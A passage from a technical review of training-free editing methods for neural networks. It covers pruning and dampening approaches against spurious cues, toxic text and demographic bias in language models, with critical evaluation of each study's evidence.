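COAR-EDIT needs few examples but a lot of computation. At 100,000 runs per image, the 60 images for the chain-link fence edit require 6 million forward passes, as many as running all 1.2 million ImageNet training images through the network five times. Gradient scores for the same images would need 60 forward and 60 backward passes. Shah and colleagues found that they could use two to five times fewer runs without losing much. With a fifth of the runs, the correlation on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.7 to 0.65.

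This trade-off is worthwhile when the network is small and labels are scarce, for example because only a specialist can label the images. It is less attractive for larger models. For Phi-2, a small language model, Shah and colleagues grouped the weights into 55,552 blocks and used 100,000 runs for every question. The scores predicted the effects of new removals fairly well, with a correlation of 0.66, but none of the five edits involved a model that writes text.

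The small example counts also exclude the labelled validation data. For Waterbirds, CelebA and CLIP, Shah and colleagues chose how many components to remove by accuracy on a separate validation set. For Waterbirds and CelebA, they used accuracy on the worst-performing subgroup, so the validation images needed subgroup labels as well as class labels.

### Cues that the user has never seen

COAR-EDIT requires examples of the fault, which users often lack when a classifier relies on Clever Hans cues, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks* (Linhardt, Müller and Montavon, 2023) gives the example of a downloaded classifier that treats a copyright tag as evidence of a horse because many of its training pictures of horses had one. None of the user's own pictures has a tag.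 The classifier labels them correctly, and maps of the pixels that influenced each answer highlight the horses themselves. The fault appears only when the user later gives it a picture of a cat with a tag.

Their method, Explanation-Guided Exposure Minimization (EGEM), weakens every part of the network that the clean examples do not use. Consider a connection with weight w from neuron i to neuron j. If aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and dⱼ measures how neuron j affects the output, the connection contributes aᵢ × w × dⱼ to the answer. Starting from the original weight w₀, the method chooses the w that minimises

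E[(aᵢ × w × dⱼ − aᵢ × w₀ × dⱼ)² + λ × (w × dⱼ)²]

where E is the average over the clean examples. The first term keeps the connection's contribution to those examples close to what it was. The second penalises the connection however rarely the examples use it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives a direct solution, and if aᵢ and dⱼ are independent, dⱼ cancels out:

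w = cᵢ × w₀, with cᵢ = E[aᵢ²] / (E[aᵢ²] + λ)

With λ = 0.1, a neuron whose squared activation averages 4 keeps 98% of its influence, one that averages 0.01 keeps 9%, and one that never activates loses all of it. Linhardt and colleagues call this soft pruning. Like the backdoor defence Fine-Pruning, it targets neurons that are inactive on clean inputs, but it weakens neurons by varying amounts and needs no training afterwards.

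This rule would not weaken a neuron that responds to both horses and tags, so a second version, PCA-EGEM, shrinks directions instead of neurons. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a layer's activations vary most across the clean examples. The method expresses each activation in terms of these directions, multiplies each part by its own factor c, and converts the result back. Patterns that the clean examples rarely produce shrink most, even if they share neurons with useful ones.

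Linhardt and colleagues choose λ to give the strongest pruning that lowers accuracy on held-out clean examples by at most 5%, because they can't measure the response to an unknown cue. They call this limit slack and recommend values between 1% and 5%.

To test the methods, researchers pruned networks using 700 clean images per class, then added the cue to every test image, whatever its class. In a set of handwritten digits where many of the eights had a small mark in the corner, the original network lost about 30% of its accuracy when every image had the mark. After pruning, the mark had almost no effect on accuracy.

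The results on realistic images were more mixed. In a collection of skin lesion images, some pictures of moles contain coloured patches. PCA-EGEM was the only method that raised accuracy on images with patches by more than 10 percentage points, but it did not remove the patches' effect completely. Retraining on the same clean images improved accuracy on clean images but barely changed it on patched ones, so leaving a cue out of new training data may not stop a network from relying on it. For watermarks on cartons, PCA-EGEM was the best method in two of three tests and retraining was best in the third. For a grey frame around pictures of mountain bikes, no method did better than the original network.

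With as few as 25 images per class, pruning usually still weakened the cue's effect, but accuracy on clean images tended to fall because such a small sample did not contain all the useful features. The method cannot distinguish a misleading feature from a useful one that is missing from the examples.

PCA-EGEM also worked on text. Linhardt and colleagues trained a small transformer to judge film reviews after adding "But that's just my unrefined opinion" to a quarter of the positive ones. When they added the sentence to every test review, accuracy fell from 92.4% to 50%, no better than guessing. Using 2,000 clean reviews, PCA-EGEM raised accuracy on the altered reviews to 88.8% but lowered it to 90.1% on ordinary ones. The network had mainly learned to respond to "fine", one of the pieces it splits "unrefined" into, and the sentence did not become a cue without that word.

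In a test on CelebA, PCA-EGEM used 200 clean examples of each class to make a blond-hair detector less sensitive to shirt collars, which the detector had treated as evidence against blond hair. The detector then found more of the blond men and more of the blond people wearing neckties. But it found fewer of the blond people in hats or in blurry pictures, where hair is hard to see and indirect evidence had been useful.

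### Letting a person judge the features

In other cases, every available example contains the cue. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using only male professors and female nurses. Gender predicts the label perfectly in this data, so comparing target and reference examples cannot separate gender from profession. In their method, SHIFT, a person judges which of the network's features should matter.

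Single neurons are hard to judge because they mix concepts, so SHIFT first needs a feature dictionary. This is a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few features from a long list:

x = f₁ × v₁ + f₂ × v₂ + … + b + ε

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction, fᵢ is the strength of that feature in the current text, b is a constant and ε is the part the dictionary fails to capture. Training penalizes large ε and large fᵢ, so most features are zero on any given text. Marks and colleagues trained dictionaries for every layer of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, with 64 times as many features as each vector has entries. Each dictionary required about 2 billion tokens of text and still failed to capture 1% to 15% of the variation.

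They then estimated from gradients how much each feature affected the classifier's answers and kept the 67 most important. To interpret a feature, they looked at the texts that activated it most strongly and the words it made more or less likely. They judged 55 features irrelevant to profession, such as one that promotes language associated with women, and set their strengths to zero. This leaves the language model's weights unchanged, but the dictionaries must run alongside the model to compute the strengths.

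The test set contained equal numbers of men and women in each profession. The table shows how often the classifier's answers matched the person's profession, how often they matched the profession associated with the person's gender in training, and its accuracy on the worst of the four profession-gender groups. All numbers are percentages, and 50 in the gender column means gender no longer predicts the answer.

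| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then further training on the same biographies | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features chosen with balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

SHIFT classified profession as accurately as removing 55 features chosen using balanced data, and it did better on the worst-performing group. Removing 55 neurons was much less effective, even when they were chosen using balanced data. Marks and colleagues also tried to judge neurons by hand but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. The best result includes further training, so it is not training-free.

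This evidence is strong, but the test is narrow because the model is tiny, there are only two professions, and most people would recognise a feature for female pronouns as irrelevant. A misleading cue in medical records might be much harder to spot. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), an overview, illustrates SHIFT with much the same example of gender and profession.

### What the user has to know

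| Method | Knowledge of the fault | Data | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| COAR-EDIT | which examples show it | a few target and reference examples, often a labelled validation set | up to 100,000 or more runs per example |
| EGEM and PCA-EGEM | none, if the clean examples are free of the cue | 25 to 700 correctly classified clean examples per class | accuracy on features missing from those examples |
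| SHIFT | none in advance, but a person must recognise irrelevant features | labelled examples, all of which may contain the cue | training the dictionary and inspecting features |

When users can collect even ten examples of a fault, COAR-EDIT is the safest choice, because they can test the edit on similar examples. PCA-EGEM and SHIFT are for users who cannot run that check. With PCA-EGEM, they can measure how much accuracy they lose on clean data but not how much protection they gain. With SHIFT, if they have no balanced data, they can rely only on their own judgement of the features.

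One option is to create the missing examples, as *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) does. Linhardt and colleagues suggest keeping the original network after pruning and watching for inputs on which it and the pruned network disagree. Some of those inputs will contain the unknown cue, and the user could label them and use them as target examples.

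## Toxic text from language models

To measure how often a language model writes rude or hateful text, researchers have it continue many prompts and score the results with a separate classifier. They can't check its output against correct labels, as they would with an image classifier, because an unfinished sentence has no single correct continuation. The measured effect of an edit therefore depends on how good the classifier that scores the text is.

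### How researchers measure toxicity

Researchers often take prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 99,000 sentence beginnings. Some are toxic, but harmless ones can also lead to toxic continuations. Researchers often score text with the Perspective API, an online service from Google that rates the toxicity of each text from 0 to 1.

*Whispering Experts* (Suau, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024) drew 5,000 of these prompts at random and generated 25 continuations of each. It measures the chance that at least one of the 25 is toxic, which can make an improvement look small. If each continuation has a 10% chance of being toxic, the chance that at least one is toxic is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or 93%. Halving each continuation's risk to 5% lowers this only to 72%.

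Google can change Perspective without notice, so Suau and colleagues looked for a fixed replacement among seven public classifiers. Perspective labelled 55.7% of their texts as toxic, while the seven alternatives labelled between 6.0% and 87.8%. The one they chose labelled 41.2%. Its agreement with Perspective was 0.66, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Earlier studies cited by Suau and colleagues found that Perspective often flags harmless text as toxic, and that swear words and the names of social groups strongly affect its scores. An edit could therefore lower the score by making a model swear less, even if its text stays hostile, or by making it mention minorities less. The score also does not measure whether a model treats groups unequally in polite text.

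### Relevance propagation and the differential score

Hatefi and colleagues look for neurons that matter more for toxic text than for ordinary text. They score neurons by layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the model's output backwards through the layers. If neuron i has activation aᵢ and its connection to neuron j has weight wᵢⱼ, it contributes zᵢⱼ = aᵢ × wᵢⱼ to neuron j's sum zⱼ. Its share of neuron j's relevance Rⱼ is

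Rᵢ←ⱼ = Rⱼ × zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε × sign(zⱼ))

and its own relevance is the total of these shares:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rᵢ←ⱼ

The constant ε, about one millionth, prevents division by zero but does little to keep the shares small when contributions nearly cancel. If two inputs contribute 3 and −2.9, their sum is 0.1, and a relevance of 1 splits into shares of 30 and −29. The share Rᵢ←ⱼ is also the score of the weight wᵢⱼ, so the same calculation can rank neurons or weights.

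Hatefi and colleagues average each component's relevance over the general examples and over the toxic ones, then subtract:

Rₖ(diff) = R̄ₖ(general) − R̄ₖ(toxic)

The method subtracts each component's average relevance on toxic text from its average relevance on general text, and removes the components with the lowest differences. A neuron with an average relevance of 0.02 on general text and 0.30 on toxic text has a difference of −0.28 and is a good candidate for removal. But relevance can be negative, so a neuron with −0.28 on general text and 0 on toxic text has the same difference, although it contributes nothing to toxicity.

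Hatefi and colleagues tested pruning on OPT-125M, an open language model with 125 million weights. The toxic examples were 93 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that led to responses with a Perspective score of at least 0.9, and the general examples were 128 samples of web text. They removed 100 neurons, about 0.3% of those in the first layers of the feed-forward blocks. Average toxicity fell significantly, and in the best case perplexity on Wikipedia text did not rise. Choosing neurons by relevance scores worked better than choosing them by gradients or Wanda. They show toxicity and perplexity in graphs and do not state the values before and after pruning.

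This is weak evidence that the edit works on new prompts, because the same 93 prompts were used to choose the neurons and to measure toxicity. The original responses all scored at least 0.9, which left little room for the scores to rise, so almost any change in the wording would have lowered the average.

*The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports that causal importance in reasoning models cannot be localised to fewer than about 100 neurons, because the effects of single neurons cancel. If the same is true of toxicity, the smallest edit this approach allows is about 100 neurons.

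Hatefi and colleagues also used the method to reduce repetition. Given the words "Love is something that", OPT-125M wrote "is shared by all" and then repeated the whole sentence. They asked ChatGPT for prompts likely to cause repetition and kept 53 for which fewer than half of the tokens in the response were distinct. Removing about 7,000 weights, 0.03% of those in the same layers, made the responses more varied with little change in perplexity. Removing 20 neurons also helped, but they recommend removing individual weights for this problem. Here too, they tested on the same prompts they used for scoring.

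Relevance propagation requires one forward and one backward pass per example. For a text of 2,048 tokens on TinyLlama, a larger model than OPT-125M, this took about 5 seconds and 60 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with about 1 second and 5 gigabytes for Wanda.

### Dampening neurons that detect toxicity

Suau and colleagues weaken neurons instead of removing them. Their method, AURA, treats every neuron as a small toxicity detector. They ran 500 toxic and 2,000 harmless comments from Jigsaw, a labelled collection of Wikipedia comments, through each model and recorded each neuron's highest activation on each comment. They then calculated the neuron's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment activates it more than a randomly chosen harmless one. A neuron that cannot tell them apart has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has 1. Every neuron above 0.5 has its activation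 z multiplied by a factor α:

α = 1 − 2 × (AUROC − 0.5)

z′ = α × z

A neuron with an AUROC of 0.6 keeps 80% of its activation, and one with 0.9 keeps 20%. The strongest detectors in the models tested kept about 20% to 30%. The method needs only forward passes and has no settings to tune. Multiplying the neuron's input weights and bias by α makes the change permanent, so the edited model runs as fast as the original.

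A neuron that responds to toxic text does not necessarily help generate it. As a check, Suau and colleagues dampened randomly chosen neurons in MPT-7B, a model with 7 billion weights. Perplexity got worse and toxicity hardly changed, so the choice of neurons mattered.

### Removal and dampening at equal perplexity

Suau and colleagues also tried setting the best detectors to zero. For each model, they searched for the number of neurons that gave the lowest toxicity while raising perplexity by less than 2 points. The table gives toxicity as the percentage chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic.

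| Model | Toxicity, original | Toxicity, zeroed | Toxicity, dampened | Perplexity change, zeroed | Perplexity change, dampened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 38.2 | 34.8 | 28.9 | −0.17 | −0.96 |
| Falcon-7B | 38.2 | 34.6 | 18.0 | −0.01 | +0.52 |
| Falcon-40B | 39.5 | 38.9 | 24.3 | −0.01 | +0.24 |
| MPT-7B | 33.3 | 29.0 | 18.7 | +0.06 | +0.34 |
| MPT-30B | 39.2 | 34.1 | 24.0 | +0.06 | +0.26 |
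| Llama-2-7B | 37.9 | 13.1 | 21.8 | +1.94 | +1.98 |
| Mistral-7B | 38.0 | 10.3 | 17.3 | +0.54 | +0.72 |

Dampening reduced toxicity more than zeroing did in the first five models. Zeroing raised perplexity less in all of these except GPT2-XL, but zeroing more neurons would not have made it as effective as dampening, because the search had already allowed perplexity to rise by up to 2 points. In MPT-7B, zeroing more than about 2,000 neurons increased both toxicity and perplexity, and zeroing every neuron with an AUROC above 0.5 raised perplexity above 1,000.

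In Llama-2 and Mistral, zeroing worked better, giving less toxicity at the same or lower perplexity. Suau and colleagues also tried multiplying all the chosen neurons by one constant, and the best constant for Mistral was zero. They point out that these two models have a different kind of feed-forward block, in which one set of activations multiplies another. Many later models use such blocks, so the results for the five older designs may be weak evidence about current ones.

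However, two edits that result in the same perplexity can do different amounts of damage. Zeroing lowered Llama-2's score on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, by 17.2 points, while dampening lowered it by only 2.6. In Mistral, the losses were 6.5 and 2.6 points. Dampening also did serious damage in some models. It lowered Falcon-7B's score from 38.2% to 22.7%, while zeroing barely changed it. Part of this 15.5-point loss came from longer answers, which the test marks as wrong even if they contain the right name. Counting answers that contain the right name as correct reduces the loss to about 9 points.

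The toxicity scores may also favour AURA, because the replacement classifier was trained on data from Jigsaw, which was also the source of the comments used to find the neurons. The classifier's scores correlate strongly with Perspective's and may be similarly unreliable on text containing swear words or group names. Because of this second concern, Suau and colleagues asked people to compare continuations from the original and dampened models. The annotators judged the dampened model's text less toxic in 35% of pairs and more toxic in 14%, but less coherent in 32% and more coherent in 14%. For Llama-2, they judged it less coherent in half of the pairs. Some loss of coherence may be unavoidable, since the most coherent way to continue an insult is often with another insult.

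AURA worked against some instructions to be offensive but was less effective against others. Telling the chat version of Falcon-7B not to say anything nice produced a toxicity of 68.4%, which dampening reduced to 27.2%. When the prompt asked for the words of a "combative, unethical, and foolish person", toxicity fell only from 76.7% to 69.7%. Suau and colleagues suggest that the Jigsaw comments did not cover these traits. If so, a user who wants to suppress another kind of bad language needs examples of it.

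### Projecting toxic directions out of the weights

Toxicity may also correspond to a direction that many neurons share, so that no single neuron accounts for it. Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, remove such directions from the output weights of the feed-forward blocks. Their method, ProFS, starts with pairs of toxic and harmless texts. At each edited layer, every text gives one vector. The toxic vectors form the rows of a matrix X⁺, and the harmless ones form the rows of X⁻. The edit has three steps:

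T = (X⁺ − X⁻) × (I − μμᵀ / ‖μ‖²)

P = v₁v₁ᵀ + … + vₖvₖᵀ

W′ = (I − P) × W

In the first step, μ is the average of the harmless vectors and I is the identity matrix. Multiplying by the bracket removes the part of each difference that lies along μ. In the second step, v₁ to vₖ are the k directions along which the remaining differences are largest. The third step changes the output weights W so that the block can no longer add anything along those directions. For example, if the toxic direction is (0.6, 0.8) and a block used to add (2, 1) to the residual stream, the part along the toxic direction is (1.2, 1.6), so the edited block adds (0.8, −0.6). Although this deletes something, it is a weight edit because both numbers change.

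In GPT-2-medium, a model with 355 million weights, the two largest directions corresponded to swear words and insults. The next two corresponded to topics such as politics. Uppaal and colleagues first estimated k statistically, then compared several values by cross-validation and chose 2 for this model. The average μ corresponded to punctuation and common words such as "the". Skipping the first step gave the lowest toxicity, 9.9%, but perplexity rose to 94.9 and the model wrote nonsense, so toxicity alone was not enough to identify the best model.

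With all three steps and 500 pairs, ProFS reduced toxicity from 48.0% to 26.8% and raised perplexity from 29.7 to 32.5. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts, reduced toxicity only to 36.4% with 2,000 pairs, but barely changed perplexity, at 29.9. In four larger models, with 6 to 7 billion weights, ProFS changed average accuracy on seven general tests by less than one point. Uppaal and colleagues report that it almost always reduced toxicity more than DPO did.

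With 500 pairs, editing GPT-2-medium took 16 seconds, compared with 187 for DPO. Fifty pairs were enough for a large reduction in toxicity, but the user must still choose k and the layers, and a poor choice can badly damage the model.

ProFS also tolerates wrong labels. Swapping the two texts of a pair turns its difference vector t into −t, but the directions depend only on ttᵀ, which stays the same. In tests on GPT-2, mislabelling half of the pairs had almost no effect. The drawback is that the edit removes whatever differs most between the texts of a pair, whether or not it is toxic, because the calculation uses the labels only for the average μ.

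### Cutting connections

Removing a whole attention head stops it from influencing any later component. Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), in *Circuit Breaking*, instead cut single connections between components. They describe GPT-2-small as a graph with 158 nodes: the input, the output, 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward blocks. The graph has 11,611 connections, which carry the outputs of earlier nodes to later ones.

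Each connection has an adjustable number w between 0 and 1. The receiving component gets

w × v + (1 − w) × r

where v is the sender's actual output and r is its replacement, either zero or the sender's average output. Gradient descent adjusts all these numbers to minimise

L(ordinary text) − α × L(toxic text) + λ × (penalty for cuts)

L is the average prediction loss, and α and λ balance the three aims. After training, the method rounds every w to 0 or 1. It never changes the model's own weights, but it learns a mask, so it is a borderline case of training-free editing. The cuts also need code that runs with the model, because setting a head's weights to zero would cut all its connections at once.

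For ordinary text, Li and colleagues used 10,000 samples of web pages. For toxic text, they used posts with Perspective scores above 0.9 from a 4chan message board. They scored the results with Detoxify, another toxicity classifier. In the table, the worst prompts are those for which the original model's continuations scored above 0.9.

| Version | Toxicity, all toxic prompts | Toxicity, worst prompts | Loss on toxic text | Loss on ordinary text | Loss on ordinary text after toxic text |
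|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.453 | 0.944 | 4.954 | 4.264 | 4.617 |
| 12 connections set to zero | 0.328 | 0.567 | 5.027 | 4.280 | 4.623 |
| 84 connections set to their average | 0.280 | 0.441 | 4.895 | 4.180 | 4.515 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.009 | 0.008 | 11.817 | 4.240 | 7.402 |

Fine-tuning, which pursued the first two aims by changing the weights directly, almost eliminated toxic continuations. Its damage appears only in the last column, where toxic text comes before the ordinary text. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, rose there from about 101 to about 1,640. The fine-tuned model was almost useless after toxic text, while the models with cut connections were unaffected. For a system that has to answer or summarise abusive messages, this damage could matter more than the remaining toxicity.

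Li and colleagues intended the cuts to make the model worse at predicting toxic text, but with 84 cuts its loss on toxic text was slightly lower than the original model's. It nevertheless wrote less toxic text, and the experiment does not show why.

### Harmless text about minorities and violence

An edit that suppresses slurs may also damage harmless text on the same subjects, such as a news report about a hate crime. The four toxicity papers measured side effects on Wikipedia or web text and on general benchmarks, where such damage is easy to miss. Suppose 1% of the test text is about minorities, and an edit doubles the model's perplexity on that text. The average loss rises by 0.01 × ln 2, or about 0.007, so overall perplexity rises by 0.7%, for example from 5.98 to 6.02. Dampening raised MPT-7B's perplexity from 5.98 to 6.32, an increase large enough that it could include damage of this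 kind.

Such damage is plausible because of how these methods select what to change. If many toxic comments mention a minority and few harmless ones do, a neuron that responds to the group's name has a high AUROC, and AURA weakens it. ProFS could likewise remove the direction that represents the group. A toxicity classifier that reacts to the names of groups would then score the edited model's text as less toxic.

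After dampening, MPT-7B's perplexity on hateful comments about people's identity rose from 164.5 to 359.7, as intended. Measuring perplexity on harmless text about the same groups would show how much of the increase is due to hatred and how much to the subject. Users can reduce the risk that dampening also affects harmless text by including such text among the reference examples and keeping some of it back for testing.

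Perplexity can also miss much larger losses. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, pruning by importance scores computed from the answer tokens destroyed reasoning accuracy while barely changing perplexity. Toxicity edits might do the same to newer reasoning models, but the four toxicity papers did not test any. The newest models in their toxicity experiments are from 2023, and Hatefi and colleagues' 2025 paper tested toxicity edits on a model from 2022. Checking that these edits preserve a current model's reasoning therefore requires testing it directly.

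## Racial and other demographic bias in language models

A language model can treat people unequally without writing anything offensive. For example, it may advise a buyer to offer less for a car when the seller's name suggests that the seller is Black. Each answer looks harmless on its own, so the bias shows only when someone compares many answers that ought to be the same. The prompts used in this comparison can also supply the examples for an edit, with prompts about one group as target examples and the same prompts about another group as reference examples.

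### Prices that depend on a name

*Breaking Down Bias* (Ma, Salinas and colleagues, 2025) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model with 8 billion weights, how much a user should offer for a product. Prompts for the same product differed only in the seller's name. People strongly associate the 64 names used, such as Jamal Washington and Hunter Becker, with Black or white Americans. The model answered 100 times for each combination of name and product. Ma and colleagues started with 30 products and kept the ten with the largest differences, including a car, a chair and a piano, so the results describe some of the model's worst cases.

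They measured bias by the standardised mean difference (SMD):

SMD = (average offer for Black names − average offer for white names) / s

where s is the pooled standard deviation, which measures how much the offers vary within each group. If sellers with Black names get an average offer of $8,000, sellers with white names get $8,600 and s is $1,000, the SMD is −0.6. The real average over the ten products was −0.59.

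Ma and colleagues score neurons with a version of Wanda that sums activation times weight over the prompt's tokens. They also count units in the attention blocks as neurons. They score each attention head by the largest attention weight that any later token gives to the name. A head that attends strongly to the name can pass information about race to the rest of the text.

They average each score over the names in each group and rank the components twice, once for each group. The neurons to remove are

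D = {top 40% for Black names} minus {top 35% for white names}

The rule selects the top 40 attention heads for Black names, excluding any that are also in the top 5 for white names. Shapira and colleagues' edit against sycophancy uses a similar exemption rule.

Because the cut-offs are unequal, the rule removes neurons even when the groups do not differ. Suppose there are 100 neurons and both rankings are identical. The rule selects the first 40, spares the first 35, and removes the neurons ranked 36th to 40th, which have nothing to do with race. With real rankings it always removes at least 5% of the neurons, and because the prompts differ only in a name, many of those may also be unrelated to race. For heads, identical rankings would make the rule remove 35 heads and spare the five that attend to names most. Ma and colleagues do not report a random control.

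### Moving the edit to other prompts

To test whether the model has general "bias neurons" that affect its answers in every situation, Ma and colleagues tried three edits on each product. The first removed the components found with that product's own prompts. The second removed only the components found for all nine other products. The third removed those that appeared in all nine sets of components found with different kinds of prompt, which asked about the cost of services, the hours to budget for hobbies, and the share of income to save for expenses such as childcare.

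| Source of the removed components | SMD, neurons | SMD, heads |
|---|---|---|
| None removed | −0.59 | −0.59 |
| The same product | +0.07 | −0.17 |
| The nine other products | −0.20 | −0.31 |
| Services, activities and finance | −0.37 | −0.57 |

Removing neurons worked better than removing heads in all three cases. Removing neurons chosen with the product's own prompts left only a small difference, in the opposite direction. This is a best case, because the test used the same prompts. With components chosen using other kinds of prompt, removing neurons reduced the SMD by 37%, and removing heads reduced it by only 3%. Ma and colleagues conclude that the model represents racial bias partly as a general concept and partly in ways that depend on the context.

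The comparison is flawed because the three edits differ in size as well as in origin. The second and third edits remove only components that appear in nine sets, so they remove far fewer than the first. Ma and colleagues note that the third edit changed the model least. A smaller edit would probably reduce bias less even if bias worked the same way in every context. One could separate the two explanations by removing the full set of neurons for pianos while testing on cars, or by removing equal numbers of neurons in all three cases.

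Between 12% and 16% of the neurons selected for another kind of prompt were also in the set for a given product. Chance alone would produce an overlap equal to the share of all neurons that are in the product's set, which is at least 5%. If that share is much higher than 5%, the observed overlap could be close to chance.

To check for side effects, Ma and colleagues calculated the share of answers that contained a number within the range of the unpruned model's answers. It stayed at 0.98 or above for every edit. This test only shows that the model still gives a possible price, so a model that answered every question about cars with the same figure could pass. The test also appears to use one range for all products, in which case a chair at the price of a used car would count as plausible. It does not cover the model's knowledge, reasoning or treatment of other groups, even though the first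 edit removes at least 5% of the neurons.

General damage could even improve the main result. If pruning makes the offers more erratic and doubles s, the SMD halves while the gap in dollars stays the same. Ma and colleagues provide some reassurance by repeating the analysis with the earth mover's distance, which measures how far the offers in one group would have to shift to match those in the other. They again found that the edits worked less well when the components came from other contexts.

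### Neurons that react to a changed word

Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, looked for much smaller edits. They wrote 70 pairs of English prompts that differ in one word, such as "The [Christian/Muslim] was applying for the job. The interviewer thought". The pairs cover age, gender, physical appearance, race and religion, and both prompts in a pair have the same number of tokens. They recorded the activation of every feed-forward neuron on each prompt and averaged it over the tokens. If aₖ(p) and a′ₖ(p) are the averages for the two prompts of pair p, the neuron's score is

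Bₖ = (1/n) × Σ |aₖ(p) − a′ₖ(p)|

where n is the number of pairs in the category. They then pruned the neurons with the highest scores.

The edited models were tested on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. The text contains the answer in the disambiguated questions but not in the ambiguous ones, where the right choice is that nobody can tell. A positive bias score means that the model's answers lean towards the stereotype, a negative score means they lean against it, and zero is ideal. The table gives the scores for religion in two versions of Llama-3.2, with 1 and 3 billion weights.

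| Model | Neurons removed | Ambiguous, % | Disambiguated, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0 | 5.33 | 3.74 |
| 1B | 1 | 5.00 | 4.76 |
| 1B | 5 | 3.67 | 4.63 |
| 1B | 40 | 6.67 | 6.62 |
| 3B | 0 | 6.00 | 3.84 |
| 3B | 5 | 6.67 | 4.00 |
| 3B | 20 | 1.50 | −1.67 |

Removing 20 neurons from the 3B model reduced bias on ambiguous questions by three-quarters and changed the sign of the disambiguated score. In the 1B model, removing five neurons reduced the ambiguous score, but removing 40 raised both scores above their starting values. Removing five neurons helped the 1B model but slightly hurt the 3B model, so these results give no way to predict how many neurons to remove.

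### Why the sign matters

Martra and colleagues attribute this pattern to the absolute value in their formula. It removes the sign of each difference, so the score measures how strongly a neuron reacts to the changed word but not whether the reaction makes a stereotyped answer more or less likely. An example with four invented neurons illustrates the problem.

| Neuron | Change in activation from "Christian" to "Muslim" | Effect of this change on a stereotyped answer | Unsigned score |
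|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.5 | more likely | 0.5 |
| 2 | +0.5 | less likely | 0.5 |
| 3 | −0.5 | more likely | 0.5 |
| 4 | +0.1 | more likely | 0.1 |

Neurons 1, 2 and 3 have the same score. Removing neuron 1 or 3 reduces the bias, while removing neuron 2 increases it, because neuron 2 was suppressing the stereotype. Removing the top-scoring neurons can therefore reduce or increase bias, depending on whether neurons that promote the stereotype or neurons that suppress it dominate the selection, and the effect can reverse as more neurons are selected.

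The effects on the model's generated text were also mixed. In the 1B model's original continuation, a police officer threatened to shoot a Black man. After Martra and colleagues removed five neurons associated with race, the officer only wanted to search him. But in a story about a Latino family moving into a neighbourhood, the edited model wrote that the neighbours "started to hate them", which the original model had not written.

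Martra and colleagues propose fixing this with new prompt pairs in which one prompt is known to produce the biased answer, so that the difference can keep its sign. This would separate neuron 3 from neurons 1 and 2, but it wouldn't separate those two from each other, because both are more active on "Muslim". That would require a score that measures how each neuron affects the answer, either with gradients or by removing the neuron.

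An unsigned score also doesn't reliably show how much a neuron affects the model's answers. In the 1B model, the top neuron for religion scored 32% higher than the next one, but removing it changed the overall BBQ scores by only about 0.1 points. Martra and colleagues suggest that the rest of the network compensated, but the neuron may instead react strongly while having little influence on the answer. The average score was highest in the final layer for every model, language and category they tested. They take this to mean that the bias is located there, but the same result would occur if activations in that layer were larger than in the others.

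Some of the changes in score may be noise. In six of eight edits to the 1B model, the overall scores on ambiguous and disambiguated questions moved in opposite directions, which Martra and colleagues interpret as evidence that the neurons regulate bias instead of storing it. If each edit had an even chance of moving the two scores in opposite directions, six or more of the eight would do so about one time in seven.

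### Whether bias has circuits of its own

After the edits, the 1B model kept an average of 99.49% of its performance on five general benchmarks. Martra and colleagues conclude that bias and general abilities depend on separable circuits, which are groups of components that together perform one function.

The figure is weak evidence for this because it averages four edits that removed only 5 or 20 of 131,072 neurons. Most networks would keep working after losing 20 neurons, whatever those neurons did, and Martra and colleagues say that transformers tolerate such losses well. They did not measure general abilities after the 40-neuron edit, although the paper's abstract links the figure to edits of up to 40 neurons. They also did not measure them after removing 20 neurons from the 3B model, the edit that changed religious bias most. The percentages overstate how much ability the models kept,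 because they include what a model scores by guessing. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the 1B model scores 32% and guessing gives 25%, so a model that had lost all its knowledge would still keep 78% of its score.

Like Ma and colleagues, they do not report a random control. Removing 20 random neurons many times would show whether the 99.49% benchmark result and the change in BBQ scores depend on which neurons are removed. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) includes such a test for neurons in Llama-3.1, with 50 random selections for each type of stereotype. The neurons chosen by its scoring method brought the model closer to preferring stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences equally often. They also harmed its language less than random choices did in every domain except professions, where they harmed it slightly more.

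Martra and colleagues also argue that each kind of bias has a mostly separate circuit. They compared the top 1% of neurons for different categories using the Jaccard index, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. The index was between 0.204 and 0.324 in the two Llama models. They conclude that 66% to 88% of each category's neurons belong to no other category, but these values imply at most 66%. Two equally large sets with an index J share 2J / (1 + J) of their members, so even the lowest value, 0.204, means that they share 34%. Edits in one category also affected others. In Salamandra-2B, a model trained with a large amount of Spanish, removing neurons selected for age moved the religion score on ambiguous Spanish questions from −9.72% to as low as −14.81%.

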